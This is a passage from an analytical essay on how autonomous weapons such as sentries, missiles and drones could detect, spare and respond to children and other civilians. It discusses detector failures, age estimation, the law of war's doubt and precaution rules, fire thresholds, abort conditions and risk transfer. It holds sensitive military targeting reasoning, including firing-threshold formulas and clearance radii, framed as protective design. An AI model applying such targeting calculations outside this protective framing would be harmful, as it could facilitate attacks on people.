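The effects are artificial, and the students do not claim that they match any particular fire or storm. They also tested one detector on 300 real night images, where it found 2 of 759 people. Darkness was probably not the only reason it missed so many, because the images showed city streets and it was trained on staged rescue scenes. Extra training on darkened images raised the share of people found in simulated low light to between 6% and 19%, but the retrained detector found only 4 of the 759 people in the real night images.

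Thermal cameras work in the dark, but they need a person to be warmer than the background, so hot ground is a problem. Venkat and Anjali discuss another team that combined thermal images from many points along a drone's path to see through leaves. The team found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert. The drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and the people kept still. An army could search a small wood this way before an attack, but the method would not work for a missile in flight.

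### Estimating age

Age-estimation software usually analyzes a person's face, sometimes together with the body. It learns from pictures of people whose ages are known, and researchers report its mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age. If it estimates that a six-year-old is eight and a ten-year-old is nine, the mean absolute error is 1.5 years.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (Nowak, 2026) describes a system built to find working children on farms and in workshops. A model specialised for ages 0 to 12 had an average error of 1.9 years on pictures of children. Widely used open-source tools were wrong by 19 to 23 years on similar pictures and systematically classified children as adults. If an army gave its sentry ordinary age-estimation software, a rule meant to protect children could therefore rarely apply to them.

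The specialist model would not solve the sentry's problem either. It covers ages only up to 12, while many child soldiers are teenagers, and an error of two years matters most around the legal limits of 15 and 18. Nowak also tested the whole system with six cameras for 17 days on a working farm in Zimbabwe. Even after improvements, it counted between 1.8 and 3.9 times as many children as the attendance register listed. Camera placement mattered more than the choice of model. The system still could not estimate the ages of children under seven from their faces, and where faces were small and lit from behind, people could not verify the estimated ages either.

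From above a road, a missile would rarely get a clear view of a face. It could estimate age from body size instead, but then it might classify a crouching adult as a child and a tall 14-year-old as an adult. The first error would make the attacker forgo a strike, but the second may kill a child, so a designer who must use size should set the size limit for children high.

### Judging what a person is doing

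Even perfect detection and age estimation would not settle whether someone is a lawful target, because that often depends on what the person means to do. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, suggests that a robot might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. He does not claim that this would be enough to obey the law. A boy carrying his father's rifle home would match the pattern, and a girl with a metal toy gun might too. A sharper sensor could tell the toy from a rifle at close range, but the boy's rifle is real, and he is protected because he is not using it to fight.

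Surrender is difficult to recognise for a similar reason. The robot first has to see that a soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands, which is harder than recognising that he is a soldier. The signals also differ between countries and types of unit. Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising that the soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's power, and to communicate this so clearly that ignoring it would be unreasonable.

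A soldier who raises his hands may also be pretending to surrender. If a robot spares everyone who does this, soldiers can raise their hands until it has passed and then pick up their rifles again. If its designers make it require stronger evidence of surrender, it may shoot people who have really given up. The problem is worse if the robot cannot take prisoners, because the people who surrender to it stay where they are, with their weapons nearby.

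Sparrow examines several ways around the problem:

- The robot could ask a person for permission before every attack, but it would then be useless wherever the enemy jams its radio link.
- It could attack only other machines, or troops who are firing at the time. Either limit would remove much of its military value.
- Soldiers could carry electronic beacons that signal surrender. Militias would probably not have them, and anyone whose beacon broke could not surrender.
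- Armies could use such robots only where surrender is easy to recognise. A tank crew, for example, typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle.

He thinks the last option is the most promising. It is also the best of the four for an unexpected child, but only because it keeps the robot away from towns. A beacon would not help her, and a five-year-old does not know to raise her hands.

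Since Sparrow wrote, software has become much better at describing what people in an image are doing. That should help it recognize raised hands and white flags, but it helps less with detecting a feigned surrender, which may look exactly like a real one in an image.

*The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022) argues that these weapons would disproportionately harm people with disabilities, because bias in AI would combine with bias in armies and police forces, and because nobody has properly consulted them. A deaf girl may keep walking after being ordered to stop over a loudspeaker. A man with cerebral palsy may be unable to hold his arms above his head, and a crutch carried under one arm may look like a rifle. Having a human fire the weapon does not guarantee protection either. The article cites a 2020 news report on an officer's killing of an autistic Palestinian.

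### Why few errors can still mean many civilians

Suppose 1,000 people live near a base and 20 of them are fighters. The base's software flags 95% of fighters and only 2% of civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Living near the base | 20 | 980 |
| Flagged as fighters | 19 | about 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 960 |

The software classifies 98% of people correctly, but about half of those it flags as fighters are civilians. It flags nearly all of the fighters, but civilians outnumber them 49 to 1, so mistakenly flagging a small share of civilians adds about as many people. A program that never flagged anyone would also be right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well software tells fighters from civilians.

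In general, the share of flagged people who are civilians is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

where p is the share of the population who are fighters, s is the share of fighters the software flags and f is the share of civilians it flags. If half the people in an area are fighters, the same software is wrong about only 2% of those it flags. A weapon that passes its tests on a battlefield full of soldiers can therefore be far more dangerous in a village, even if it recognises each individual just as well.

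For civilians to make up only 1% of the people flagged near the base, the software would have to flag no more than about one civilian in 5,000. Even if testers saw no mistakes, they would need about 15,000 independent encounters with civilians to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 5,000. The 2023 audit of pedestrian detectors, which was large for its kind, included 591 children.

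People who live beside a base face a growing risk over time because they pass its sentries every day. If each day brought an independent 2% chance of a false flag, a civilian would have a 45% chance of at least one in a month. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle. Most of his neighbours would then be spared, but he would be in much more danger.

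A flag can send a guard to look rather than lead to a shot, and in that case 20 false alarms are a nuisance. How sure a machine should be before it may do more than that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Scenes unlike the training data

Engineers want a machine to detect when it meets a situation its training didn't prepare it for. It can check its confidence score, measure how much a new image differs from its training images, or run several separately trained networks and see whether their outputs disagree. All of these methods can fail because a network can respond as strongly to something entirely new as to something familiar.

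The US Air Force had this problem with an experimental program for recognising missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When it then received data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. Military Times dates his account to 2021, so the results provide little evidence about current software, and the program recognised missiles rather than people. The test still shows why a high confidence score, which would satisfy Arkin's ethical governor, is weak protection for a child in an unfamiliar setting.

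In the 2026 drone tests, Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold to give an acceptable number of false alarms in one place, and in new places it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. In an exploratory comparison, their small network found 32.7% of people when the test images came from the same recordings as the training images, and 12.3% when they came from different ones. A weapon will operate in places its designers never filmed, so anyone buying such software should ask where the test images came from.

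Missing a person entirely is a deeper problem because the software assigns confidence scores only to things it has detected. When it overlooks a child, there is no low score to trigger caution. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call such failures silent because an empty road and a road with an undetected child produce the same output. A supervisor watching that output has no reason to intervene.

A partial solution is to monitor viewing conditions instead of detections. A drone can measure how dark it is, and its operators can decide beforehand not to rely on the detector below a certain light level. The same approach could work for smoke or dust if engineers know at what density the detector starts to fail. Monitoring conditions would not help when a child is hidden under a blanket in daylight.

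### The comparison with soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that these figures are not compared with human performance. Soldiers also miss people in smoke and mistake tools for rifles, especially when they are tired or frightened. If a sentry robot misidentifies one child in 100 and an exhausted guard misidentifies three, the robot is safer.

Sparrow distinguishes three standards a robot might have to meet. The first, which Arkin defends, is how well soldiers actually perform, including the careless ones. The second is how well soldiers would perform if they made every reasonable effort. The third and strictest is near-perfection, on the ground that machines' performance has no obvious upper limit. People who care only about reducing deaths should accept the first. Those who think each person has a right not to be wrongfully attacked should ask for at least the second, because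 an army does not owe people less when it sends a robot. The second also fits the law better, since an army must take feasible precautions even if other armies neglect to.

The best-known figures that compare machines with people concern Maven, software that helps the American military find targets in satellite images and other data. In March 2026, Military Times, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report, wrote that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

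These figures are weak evidence against the optimists. They are at least two years old, and the software may have improved. They also concern military objects rather than people, and the analysts were not working under the conditions a guard faces when someone approaches in the dark. Modern War Institute (2026), at West Point, says more generally that algorithms can exceed people in the scale at which they identify objects, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

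Some evidence suggests that people are good at recognising children when conditions are easy. The two people who labelled pedestrians for the 2023 audit agreed closely on who was a child, but they had clear images and no reason to be afraid. The US Army survey from Iraq does not show how well people do in harder conditions, because it did not measure how often troops failed to recognise civilians.

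A fair test would compare soldiers and machines in the same realistic scenes, with some of the soldiers sleep-deprived and stressed. It would include children, people with disabilities and civilians carrying tools, and it would count both the people whom soldiers and machines overlooked and those they mistook for fighters. It should also include soldiers who use the software as an aid, since an army can use soldiers and software together. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged, and that, to protect civilians, an operator always orders the final strike.

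Soldiers and robots would not be equally safe even if their error rates were equal. One guard may overlook a crouching child whom the next guard would see, but 100 robot sentries running the same software may all overlook her. The fault endangers any child who crouches near one of them until an engineer discovers it and corrects them all with a single update, which no army can do with its soldiers.

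## What must the machine do when someone appears or it is unsure?

Even a good detector will sometimes pick up a blurred shape, a person of unknown status or a child who has just appeared, so designers must decide in advance how the machine will respond. Two rules in Additional Protocol I apply in these situations. Under Article 50(1), the doubt rule, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

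The doubt rule protects the child at the fence, because the sentry may misidentify her as a fighter. It does little for the six-year-old on the road beside the tank, who is clearly a civilian and is not the missile's target. She depends on the duty to cancel the attack. Neither rule governs the truck, because it is not attacking anyone.

The doubt rule also leaves a gap, because it covers only doubt about whether a person is a civilian, and sensor data often do not show whether a shape is a person at all. A heap beside the tank may be a sleeping boy or a roll of canvas, and Article 50 does not require anyone to assume it is a boy. The duty to take feasible precautions partly fills this gap, since an attacker who can take a second look before striking should do so.

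### How much doubt is enough

Some doubt almost always remains, so soldiers could hardly ever attack a person if any doubt were enough to prohibit it. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

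The United States has not joined the protocol, and its 2015 manual on the law of war denied that customary law contains any such presumption. Leading experts called this a "clear error", according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from West Point. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives.

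The change may be smaller than it looks. Lawfare, a website on law and security, sets out the argument that the earlier manual came close to stating the presumption. The new wording also does not specify how strong the information must be. When the Department of Defense announced the update, it emphasised commanders' good-faith assessments. The ICRC's test, whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", also gives no figure.

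If a figure walks towards the fence at dusk with something long over one shoulder, a British commander would ask whether substantial doubt remains about who the person is, and an American commander would ask whether the long object and the direction of travel indicate a fighter. Both could reasonably send someone to look. A sentry robot cannot act in good faith, so the American standard can apply only to the people who set it up. They need honest and reasonable grounds for believing that whatever makes the robot fire indicates a fighter in that place and at that hour, and a long object does not indicate one if the local farmers carry hoes.

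### A threshold for holding fire

Engineers may want to replace the word "doubt" with a number. Decision theory offers a way to do so. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a civilian, *H* the cost of killing a civilian and *M* the cost of sparing a fighter. Firing has an expected cost of *pH*, and holding fire has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*M*. Holding fire is therefore better when

p > M/(M + H)

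If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, then *H* = 9*M* and the threshold is 10%. At a 12% chance that the person is a civilian, the expected harm is 0.12 × 9*M* = 1.08*M* from firing and 0.88*M* from holding fire, so the machine holds its fire. At 8%, the expected harm is 0.72*M* from firing and 0.92*M* from holding fire, so it shoots. If it met 100 people who each had an 8% chance of being a civilian, it would shoot at all of them, including about eight civilians.

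To use the formula, designers must state how much they value a civilian's life. If they set *H* at 99*M*, the threshold falls to 1%, which requires a lot of caution. But the doubt rule is a presumption, which works differently from the formula.

A probability calculation can count against a person before anyone knows anything about her. If 95% of the people in a wood are fighters, an unidentified person there starts with a 5% chance of being a civilian, so a machine that fires whenever that chance is below 10% would fire. Under a presumption of civilian status, the machine would treat her as a civilian until it had information that she was not, and the makeup of the crowd around her is at best weak evidence that she is a fighter.

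Military value also changes the calculation. If the shape might be a senior commander, and the designers set *M* equal to *H* for such targets, the threshold rises to 50%, and the machine may shoot someone who is almost as likely to be a shopkeeper as a commander. The doubt rule does not include *M*, because a person's possible importance does not make him less likely to be a civilian. Britain's proviso about protecting troops brings back something like *M*, which is a good reason to read it narrowly.

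The ICRC objects more fundamentally that judgements about a person's status are contextual and qualitative, and cannot be reduced to numerical values for a target profile. The probability may also be wrong, as with the US Air Force program whose confidence was 90% but whose accuracy was 25%.

Any machine that fires at people on sensor data has a threshold, whether or not its designers admit it, so the formula is useful as a second test. The machine should first need positive evidence that this person is fighting, such as a rifle aimed at soldiers, and should then still hold its fire if the probability of error is above the threshold. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that machines would find it hard to recognise lookouts or people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone, although the law may allow soldiers to attack them. Requiring both tests would spare such people,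 which is a safer mistake than shooting civilians.

The formula works better for the truck, because the truck is not supposed to hit anyone and *M* is only the harm done by a needless stop. If killing someone is a million times worse than stopping for nothing, the truck should brake at any probability above about one in a million. No sensor can measure a probability that small, so in practice the truck should brake for anything on the road that it cannot identify.

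### When nobody is watching

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled if certain facts become apparent, but it does not specify to whom. It names nobody, unlike the preceding paragraph, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The answer was usually obvious with a bomber crew, but it is not when a missile is searching a road alone.

The rule cannot mean that the facts must become apparent to a person, because then the duty would never arise when nobody was looking, and a commander could escape it by switching off the video. But treating the missile's own detection as enough is also awkward, because a machine has no duties and no person knows a fact merely because the missile has recorded it.

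On a better reading, the duty to cancel depends on what people could feasibly have arranged to find out and act on. The ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not enough by themselves, and that attackers must keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on the law of war, likewise says that armies cannot rely only on earlier estimates and must take account of changes on the ground. Since the ICRC considers an attack to begin when the weapon is activated, its view implies that the duty to cancel lasts for the missile's whole flight.

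On this reading, an army is at fault if the missile's software detects the child but nobody connected the detector to the steering, much as it would be if it posted an observer without a radio. If no available sensor could have detected her, her presence never became apparent and there was no breach. The cases in between are harder, such as when an army leaves out a camera that would have added 5% to the missile's price.

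The more a weapon can do after launch, the more precautions are feasible. Wood compares an autonomous weapon with an artillery shell, and nobody breaks the law by failing to recall a shell, because gunners have no way to do it. The comparison does not excuse the army, however, since engineers can build a missile that turns away. The ICRC adds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

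### Turning the duty into a specification

An engineer cannot program a missile to abort if the attack has become excessive, because that requires a judgement about proportionality. She can program it to check whether the assumptions behind the commander's judgement still hold. Suppose a planner approved a strike on a tank on the basis that no civilians would be within 50 metres and that the road would stay empty until two o'clock. The missile may then strike only while all of these conditions are true:

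1. The target still matches the type of tank that the planner specified.
2. The seeker detects no more people in the danger area than the planner allowed for, which in this case is none.
3. The view is clear enough for the seeker to detect a person if one is there.
4. The missile is within its permitted area and time.
5. Nobody has sent an order to abort.

If any condition fails while the missile can still turn away, it takes a safe action that people chose beforehand, and it records the reason.

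The missile needs continuing permission to strike, so it aborts if a sensor breaks. If it instead continued until given a reason to stop, a broken sensor would let it carry on. Without the third condition, the missile would respond to smoke that hides a child as it would to an empty road. None of the listed conditions would prevent the strike if the detector missed her in clear daylight.

These rules are stricter than the law. If a child appears whom the planner did not count, the strike might still be proportionate, and Arkin's ethical governor could let it continue. Under this specification the missile turns away, because no person has judged the new situation.

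A stricter rule for protecting people causes more false alarms. Suppose the seeker checks 30 images in the final approach, wrongly detects a person in 1% of them, and aborts after any detection. If the errors were independent, it would abort about 26% of strikes on empty roads. Requiring a detection in three images in a row would almost eliminate these false alarms, but it would take longer and could miss a child who keeps disappearing behind a fence. Testers therefore need a measurable requirement, such as that the missile turn away in at least 99 of 100 trials in which a dummy one metre tall enters the danger area three seconds before impact.

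### Other responses

An abort is only one of the things a machine can do when someone appears. The alternatives depend on how much time there is and on who has appeared:

| Response | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The machine can still stop or turn away | The army loses the strike, and the abort may endanger others |
| Divert to another aiming point | The machine can still change course | Someone may be at the new point too |
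| Delay | The weapon can circle or wait | The target may leave, or more people may arrive |
| Warn | The person can hear, understand and move | A small or deaf child may not respond |
| Use less force | A milder means would stop a real attacker | Force meant for an adult may kill a child |
| Hand back to a person | Someone is ready, informed and has enough time | Nobody may answer |

Delay, when possible, is the best response to doubt because it gives the machine or its operator time to gather more information. An armed drone that can circle for another ten minutes can wait until a child has walked on. An automated sentry usually has time as well. If a child is 100 metres away and walking toward it at one metre per second, a guard has a minute to look at her before she is within 40 metres.

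Attackers have a legal duty to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Wood cites reports that some South Korean sentry weapons can call out warnings, demand surrender and recognise several signs of surrender. But a warning does not change anyone's status, so a child who keeps walking after being warned to stop is still a civilian.

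Almost everyone favours handing the decision back to a person, but this is hard to do well. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe several arrangements, using a surveillance drone as an example. An operator can watch the drone and take over when civilians appear, or people can decide before the flight that it must not fly low over civilians. In another arrangement, the machine detects a morally sensitive situation and leaves the decision to a person. This spares the operator hours of watching, but a child the sensors miss will not trigger a handover.

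The researchers also had eight soldiers walk through a mission with robots in virtual reality. Some thought control was important but did not want to be asked to approve many of the robot's actions. Participants felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Eight people are too few to prove much, but their comments suggest that requests for approval should be rare and come with a clear picture of the scene.

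Handing a decision back to a human often fails for the same reasons armies want autonomy. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention weak or jammed radio links, events too fast for a remote operator, and too many robots for the available staff. An army that bought robot sentries because it was short of guards may have no guard free to respond to them. The sentry therefore needs a safe action to take while it waits, and it must treat silence as a refusal of permission to fire.

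### Four seconds before impact

Suppose a missile is flying towards a tank at 250 metres per second while an operator watches its video. When it is 1,000 metres away, a girl runs out from behind a wall and stops beside the tank. The missile will hit in four seconds. The following times are assumptions, but they show where the delay comes from:

| Step | Operator | On-board software |
|---|---|---|
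| The image arrives | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Detecting the girl | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Deciding | 2.5 s | 0.1 s |
| The command takes effect | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Turning far enough away | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 7 s | 2.8 s |

Even a fully attentive operator would need three seconds more than he has to save her, while the software has 1.2 seconds to spare. Turning for two seconds at about three times the acceleration of gravity moves the point of impact by some 60 metres, which is enough if the warhead endangers people within 50 metres.

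The software can protect a child only if it detects her early enough. It needs 2.8 seconds, during which the missile travels 700 metres. If the seeker cannot make out a child until the missile is 600 metres away, the software is also too late, and only a limit that someone set earlier can protect her.

The planner can calculate such a limit. If the warhead is dangerous within a radius *R*, people move at speed *v* and the whole response takes time *L*, the area that has to be empty has a radius of

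R + vL

If an operator needs seven seconds, a child running at three metres per second could cover 21 metres in that time, so there should be no children within 71 metres when the last chance to abort passes. A car at 15 metres per second could cover 105 metres, so the radius for cars is 155 metres. The area includes houses, since a child may run out of any door. This requirement is fairly easy to meet in open desert but would usually rule out a strike on a village street.

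Ordering the operator to watch for civilians does not protect them in the last seven seconds. According to the revised American targeting manual, as reported by NDTV, AI is expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time from detecting a target to attacking it. If the entire cycle takes less than seven seconds, the operator cannot stop the attack. A commander who still wants a person to protect bystanders would have to slow the attack or clear the area first.

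### When stopping endangers others

A missile that turns away from the girl is still flying at 250 metres per second with fuel and explosives on board. If it blows itself up in the air, fragments fall on whoever is below. If it lands without exploding, another child may find the warhead months later. The self-neutralising mechanism that the ICRC wants in unsupervised weapons would reduce the danger from unexploded warheads but not from the falling missile.

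Navies already take falling debris into account. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that crews use the autonomous mode of Goalkeeper, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, only in open water, where debris does less harm. A missile over a town has no empty sea to fall into, so planners need to choose a place where it can come down on each stretch of its route, and check that place as carefully as they check the target.

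No place to divert a missile is perfectly safe. If the girl would almost certainly die if it continued, and a field has a 2% chance of containing one person, the missile should turn towards the field. If the only alternative is a crowded market, turning away could kill far more people. In that case, the planner made a mistake before launch by leaving the missile with only those two options.

For defensive weapons, doing nothing can be the more dangerous choice. If an air-defence system holds its fire because debris might fall on a street, the incoming rocket may hit an apartment building. A sentry that stops firing when a child appears may leave the guards exposed to armed men behind her. The truck's risks are less serious, but if it brakes hard, the vehicle behind may hit it, or it may halt a convoy in an ambush. Longer gaps between vehicles would address the risk of collision but not the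 risk of ambush. These dangers rarely justify ignoring the child, but they mean the machine needs more guidance than an instruction to stop.

### Enemies who exploit restraint

If machines hold their fire whenever a child is near, an enemy has a reason to put children near its tanks. According to another post from the Lieber Institute, the 2015 American manual made a similar argument against presuming that people are civilians, warning that unlawful fighters might exploit the presumption and so increase the risk to civilians. Van Diggelen and colleagues also mention enemies who use human shields or hide weapons in hospitals and houses of worship.

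This argument is serious because it concerns the safety of children as well as military success. Suppose a seeker detects nine out of ten children and turns away from them. If an enemy responds by placing children beside ten times as many tanks, as many children will die as before, and if it places them beside 20 times as many, twice as many will die.

Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields. It also provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. If a soldier drags a girl to a tank as a shield, she has done nothing to lose her protection.

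Turning away also leaves the tank open to later attack. Wood warns against interpreting the law so that taking hostages would make any military target untouchable, because that would reward hostage-taking. But a missile that aborts only returns the decision to a commander, who can wait, send soldiers or, if the target is important enough, order a strike she judges proportionate. The enemy gains a delay, which may be all it needs if the tanks are about to attack.

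An enemy that wants to stop machines could also use dummies dressed as children, which are easier to get than hostages and do not resist. This would be a nuisance for the attacker but much better for children than being taken hostage. An army could reduce both kinds of deception by keeping the exact conditions for an abort secret and having people review aborted strikes for patterns. It should not make the missile ignore some children at random, since that would mean killing children to deter the enemy.

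The enemy can also benefit when a machine does fire. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe opponents who spread manipulated videos to make an army look immoral, and a real video of a dead child would help them more. Nobody has good figures on how often enemies would exploit machines in either way. The possibility that they would is a reason to return more decisions to people, but it does not show that a missile should strike a child it has detected.

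### Whether a machine should refuse an order

A commander who approved a strike on an empty road would usually want the missile to turn away if a child appeared. Obeying orders conflicts more with protecting civilians if the commander knows about the child and orders the strike anyway, or if an officer orders an autonomous sentry to shoot everyone who comes near a fence. Human soldiers must refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful.

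The legal scholars Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard consider whether robots should refuse some orders in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021). They compare a robot's refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which takes over to correct a pilot's error. Countries differ on when soldiers may disobey. American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, while German soldiers may also disobey orders that violate human dignity or serve no military purpose. Grimal and Pollard therefore propose separate rules of engagement for robots.

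An advantage of refusal by a machine is that fear does not affect it, whereas a young private may shoot because he fears his officer or a court martial. Unless someone changes the code, software will refuse the same order as reliably on the hundredth day of a siege as on the first.

The aircraft comparison also shows that a safeguard can cause harm when it acts on bad sensor data. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software meant to stop the nose from pitching too high acted on faulty readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots could not regain control, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An autonomous sentry with a dirty lens might likewise mistake attacking soldiers for children and fail to defend the base.

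If Wood is right that a weapon only executes processes, a machine never really disobeys, because its refusal carries out an earlier instruction from the lawyers and engineers who wrote its rules. The dispute is therefore between those rule-writers and the officer. The rule-writers had time to think but could not see the situation, while the officer can see it but may be angry, frightened or wrong.

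For this reason, the rules should treat firing and holding fire differently. The machine should refuse a short list of plainly wrongful orders, such as an order to shoot someone it has identified as a child, and it should never fire when its operator has told it not to. Minimal restraint follows the same pattern. A mistaken refusal usually does less harm than firing by mistake, because guards can still use their own weapons.

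It is harder to decide whether an officer should be able to override a refusal. If she can do so alone, the refusal does not protect the child from the person most likely to give a bad order, but if nobody can, a faulty sensor may get soldiers killed. Arkin proposes that two people must agree to the override and that outsiders must receive a report. This is a sensible compromise for the sentry, whose guards may have a minute to decide, but it would not work for the missile, because two people cannot confer in four seconds. A missile that detects someone the planner did not count should turn away, and the commander can order another strike if she is willing to take responsibility for it.

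## Does a machine with no life to lose owe more care, and must it help?

People excuse a soldier who shoots at a shape in the dark largely because waiting could have killed him. If a sentry robot waits too long, its army may lose some money and be left with a gap in the perimeter. The robot's owners don't have the soldier's excuse, so they may have to make it wait longer than anyone could ask of a soldier.

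### How much danger soldiers must accept

Walzer's principle of due care requires soldiers to accept some risk to spare civilians. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) retells Walzer's example of Frank Richards, who had to throw grenades into French cellars during the First World War in case German soldiers were hiding there. Richards worried that families might be inside, so he called out a warning first, although this gave any Germans a chance to come out shooting. Walzer thinks people should expect this of a soldier rather than regard it as heroism.

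Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued instead in 2005 that an army should put the safety of its own soldiers below that of its country's civilians and others under its effective control, but above that of all other civilians. They reasoned that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state must protect its citizens. McMahan discusses such views under the name "priority of combatants". He adds that philosophers in the traditional camp disagree about how much risk soldiers must accept.

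Margalit and Walzer (2009), in *Israel*, argued against the ranking. In their main example, as Luban sets it out, Hezbollah fighters have captured an Israeli kibbutz and the army must retake it. The civilians inside could be Israelis, American visitors who support Israel, Americans protesting against its policies, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields. Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers must accept the same risks in all four cases. Rocker (2009), in *Bombing civilians*, quotes their rule that an army should fight near foreign civilians with "the same care as if your citizens were noncombatants".

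In a reply printed in the New York Review of Books that June, Kasher and Yadlin accepted that soldiers must bear some burden to spare civilians but denied that it has to include danger. Israel had dropped leaflets and made more than 150,000 warning calls during its recent campaign in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer answered that some people stay because they are old or ill, fear looters or have nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out who is still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk.

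In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) denied that they wanted soldiers to face no risk. They distinguished the risk that a mission requires from extra risk taken only to reduce civilian harm, and said the state owes the soldier a justification for any extra risk. They also asked why the soldier's life should count for less than that of a neighbour who ignored a warning.

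Luban has a good answer: the soldier's life does not count for less, but the soldier's own weapons create the danger to the neighbour. A state may owe its citizens more protection from enemies than it owes foreigners, but everyone has the same claim not to be killed by its army. Kasher and Yadlin's question also has little force when the neighbour is four years old and did not choose to stay.

To compare the risks, Luban uses what he calls the risk transfer ratio:

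R = C/S

If an army switches to a tactic that is safer for its soldiers, C is the added risk to civilians, S is the risk the soldiers avoid, and R is the ratio C/S. For example, shelling a house instead of entering it might reduce each soldier's risk of injury from 3% to 1% and raise each civilian's from 10% to 40%, so R is 30/2, or 15. Luban argues that imposing a large risk on others to avoid a much smaller one treats their lives as worth less. He does not expect armies to calculate R precisely, but the ratio helps show what changes when a robot replaces the soldier.

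### Replacing the soldier with a robot

If a robot goes to the cellar instead of Richards, it can call out a warning, wait and call again. If German soldiers come out shooting, the army loses a robot. As long as no soldier depends on that robot, S is now zero, so the ratio has no upper limit, and any extra risk to the family in the cellar would only protect equipment.

Arkin makes the same point as part of his wider case for armed robots. Since a commander can sacrifice them, they can follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy when they are unsure of a target. He presents this as an advantage robots could have. There is a good argument that it is also a duty:

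1. A soldier may sometimes fire at a person he has not clearly identified, because waiting could cost him his life.
2. Destroying a robot costs its army money and capability, but does not kill anyone.
3. Protecting equipment is not a good enough reason to risk killing a civilian.
4. So when only the robot is in danger, its owners must make it wait, move closer or let an attacker destroy it rather than fire at an uncertain figure.

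This argument applies only while there is doubt. Once someone has reliably identified an enemy fighter, the law generally allows an attack on him even if he threatens nobody at that moment.

The third step is the most open to dispute, because armies do spend limited money on safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person at the fence is a child and a 90% chance that he is an attacker who will destroy a $200,000 robot. Holding fire has an expected cost of $180,000, and firing has a 10% chance of killing a child. In purely financial terms, firing is better only if a child's life is worth less than $1.8 million. For a $5 million robot, that threshold rises to $45 million, so the army would have more licence to shoot the more it had paid for the machine. Few people would accept that reasoning from a watchman guarding a yacht. Force can be justified to protect the lives that depend on a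 robot, but not to save the price of the robot itself.

Lazar (2015), writing about war, argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. If so, it is worse for a robot to fire at a vague shape than to fire after a careful look, even if it kills a civilian either way. Since a robot can usually take that look first, its owners have little excuse for not programming it to do so.

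Moving closer can reduce the doubt considerably. A child who is 20 pixels tall in the robot's camera at 60 metres is 60 pixels tall at 20 metres. Sparrow points out that a weapon must recognise unarmed people, including children, as well as armed ones, so the extra detail matters even if the robot has already found a rifle nearby. But an armed robot driving towards a child may frighten her into running onto a road or draw enemy fire towards her. It should approach slowly, stop at a distance, and not follow her if she runs away.

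Kasher and Yadlin's position also supports this duty. They rank soldiers above foreign civilians because of what a state owes its citizens, and a robot is not a citizen. They accept losses that do not endanger soldiers, and losing a robot is such a loss. People who disagree about Richards can therefore agree that the robot at the cellar door has this duty.

Replacing soldiers with robots makes civilians safer only if the army uses some of the safety it gains to take more care around them. Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) warns that leaders may go to war more readily when their own troops are safe, shifting the burden of war onto civilians. An army could also use its robots to fire sooner and from farther away.

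### Soldiers nearby, scarce robots and capture

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes military ethics as a choice about whether risk should fall on combatants, non-combatants or the mission. A robot can absorb some of that risk, but if it guards soldiers or is essential to the mission, losing it shifts the risk to those soldiers or the mission.

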